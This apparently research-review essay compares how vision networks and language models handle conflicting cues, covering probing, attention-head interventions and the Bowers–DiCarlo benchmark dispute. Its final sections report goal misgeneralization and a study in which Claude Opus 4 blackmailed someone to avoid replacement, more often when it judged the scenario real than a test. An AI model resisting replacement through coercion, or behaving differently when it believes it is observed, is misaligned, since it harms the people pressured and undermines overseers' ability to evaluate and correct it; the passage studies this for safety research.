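Researchers can record all of a network's internal activity, so they can compare conflicting and consistent inputs more directly than in a brain. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) compared the two in four models that take both images and text. They paired photographs with wrong captions, such as a dog with "A photo of a cat", and asked either what the picture showed or what the caption said. Accuracy was almost always lower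 than with the picture or caption alone, whereas matching captions often improved it. Some models tended to report the picture whichever question they were asked, while others tended to report the caption for some sets of images.

The models retained information about both the picture and the caption. After the early layers, linear probes could read the category of each with high accuracy. Another probe distinguished matching pairs from conflicting ones almost perfectly in the final layers, and its accuracy peaked later than that of the category probes.

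A switching network would need this kind of information about conflict. But a probe only shows that the information is present, and Hua and colleagues accept that a model may not use it properly. Units that respond to mismatches can also take part in ordinary processing, as they do in Rideaux and Welchman's model of depth perception. Detecting a conflict is therefore not evidence that the network has a separate way of handling one.

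The organisation of activity in the last layer predicted the answers. The model tended to report the picture when conflicting pairs clustered by picture category, and the caption when they clustered by caption category. Across models, image sets and questions, the strength of this clustering correlated 0.94 with accuracy.

The researchers then intervened on attention heads, components that move information from one part of the input to another. In one model, they multiplied the output of individual heads by numbers from −10 to 10. Some heads always promoted the picture and some always the caption. Others, which they call router heads, promoted whichever source the question asked about. Amplifying a router head found with one set of images improved the answers on nearly all the other sets.

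The researchers identified these heads with conflicting pairs. To test whether a head has the same function in normal use, they could suppress it on matching pairs. The answer would probably stay correct, because either source is enough, but the score for that answer should fall if the head normally carries evidence from the picture.

Doshi and colleagues made a comparable intervention in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without category labels. They allowed each patch of an image to receive information only from patches one or two steps away. The network became much worse at recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts, especially when the restriction applied in the middle layers. Blocking information from nearby patches instead had little effect. Applying the nearby-only restriction to ordinary photographs could show how much the network depends on long-range arrangement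 when local texture is also available.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies a similar analysis to the texture-shape images themselves. It separates a network's activity into a "content" part and a "style" part. For each conflict image, the researchers looked for the images with the most similar activity in each part. The matches tended to share the image's shape category in the content part and its texture category in the style part. The network therefore still represented the two cues in partly separate ways when they disagreed, although searching with the content part also worked well for finding images with the same texture.

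These results fit a point that Jiang and colleagues take from earlier studies, that a network can encode shape in its intermediate layers even when its answer follows texture. A texture answer in a conflict is therefore poor evidence that the network did not encode the shape. The network may also encode the shape but never use it, and only an intervention can reveal this.

### Benchmarks or controlled experiments

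The dispute between Rust and Movshon and the advocates of natural stimuli has resurfaced in the debate over how to judge networks as models of human vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) object to the common claim that deep networks are the best such models. The claim rests largely on how well networks classify photographs and predict people's errors and brain responses to large sets of images. Bowers and colleagues argue that these sets leave too many features correlated. Cats have both a typical shape and typical fur, so a network that uses texture could predict brain activity that depends on shape. Bowers and colleagues borrow the example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in a completely different way.

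In one experiment, researchers added small patches of pixels to photographs, in positions that indicated the object's category, and a network learned to classify the images by the patches. The researchers then compared which images the network treated as similar with which images evoked similar activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. For some placements of the patches, the match was as good as that of a network trained on normal photographs. The researchers chose those placements to produce a match, so the experiment shows that a network can score highly on this comparison for the wrong reasons, but not that ordinary networks do.

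Bowers and colleagues also question how stable the scores are on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they predict brain recordings and human behaviour. At the time, the scores on its two sets of V1 data had a correlation of only 0.42. One network ranked in the top ten on one set and below 110th on the other.

In their reply, *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) complain that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering alternatives and favour a separate model for each phenomenon. DiCarlo and colleagues prefer to add new comparisons to a shared set of benchmarks. Bowers and colleagues answered that they too want open, shared tests and were building a collection of controlled experiments called MindSet. They named several older models that explain particular findings but can't process photographs. Many commentators regard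 processing photographs as a minimum requirement, but Bowers and colleagues call it "a perk".

Some critics agreed about the problem but not about how to fix it. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that as networks became larger and more accurate, their strategies were diverging further from human ones. They want to change how networks learn. Other commentators pointed to a transformer that was trained on 4 billion images and matched human behaviour much better, so size alone did not determine how closely a network matched humans. Li and Mur (2023), in *Neural networks need real-world behavior*, recommend tasks that are both increasingly realistic and well controlled.

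Controlled experiments sometimes favor networks. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that some networks trained without labels reproduce human illusions of gloss. Controlled experiments can also be confounded. Bowers and colleagues present the texture-shape test as a model of an informative experiment, but Burgert and colleagues later found flaws in its images. Neither the benchmark nor the full-conflict test would distinguish the adding network from the switching network.

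The argument has continued in machine learning, where Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, call for more naturalistic stimuli and tasks, and for models that can handle them. In the blog post *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, Lampinen argues that a system that learns to solve many varied problems may use different methods from one built to solve a single simple problem. A researcher who designs a simple task around a favourite theory is likely to find support for it. To keep experimental control, Lampinen suggests starting with varied natural stimuli and changing only the feature of interest, and cites the texture-shape images as an example.

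In a comment below the post, Bowers replied that people in simple experiments have already had a lifetime of varied experience, so even an artificial stimulus can test the solution their brains have reached. This is a good argument for testing with artificial stimuli, and it applies equally to a network trained on millions of photographs. It does not address Lampinen's point about building models, since a model designed only to reproduce a simple experiment may use a method that fails on anything more complicated. The two positions are compatible if researchers train models on varied natural inputs, test them with controlled changes, and then check the conclusions on natural inputs again.

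### Coins at the end of the level

Goals can coincide in training, as cues do. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. Reaching the coin earned the reward, but an agent that ran to the end did equally well. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, agents often ran past it to the end.

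This test puts the two goals in full conflict, so it shows which one the agent follows but not how much each normally matters. An agent drawn to both the coin and the end, but more strongly to the end, could behave the same way. Researchers could learn more by moving the coin a few steps from the end, or by removing it and seeing whether the agent hesitates.

For safety, however, the full conflict matters in its own right, because people want to know what an agent will do when its goals require different actions. Researchers can also change what the agent does. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, agents ran past it less often. Training then included conflicts, so it could favour going to the coin.

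### Language models that recognise a test

With language models, the artificial look of a test may change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. If one of each were picked at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

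Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) suggests how much a model's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks a situation is real. In a fictional office scenario, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was a test. The experimenters did not assign these beliefs, so whatever led the model to call the scenario real may also have made blackmail more likely. But if the belief caused even part of the difference, the overall rate of blackmail in the test would be a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

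The checks for image networks have counterparts here. Researchers can keep the temptation the same and vary only the details that reveal the test, such as convenient coincidences or implausible names. They can put a harmless request in an equally artificial setting to measure the effect of the setting alone. They can also use the results to predict how often a behaviour occurs in records of real use, though rare behaviour would require very many records.

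A network trained on photographs may never have seen a cat with elephant skin, but a language model has probably read about safety tests and may have seen similar scenarios in training. Its response to an artificial test may therefore be learned, which makes a switch between two ways of behaving more plausible for a language model than for an image network.
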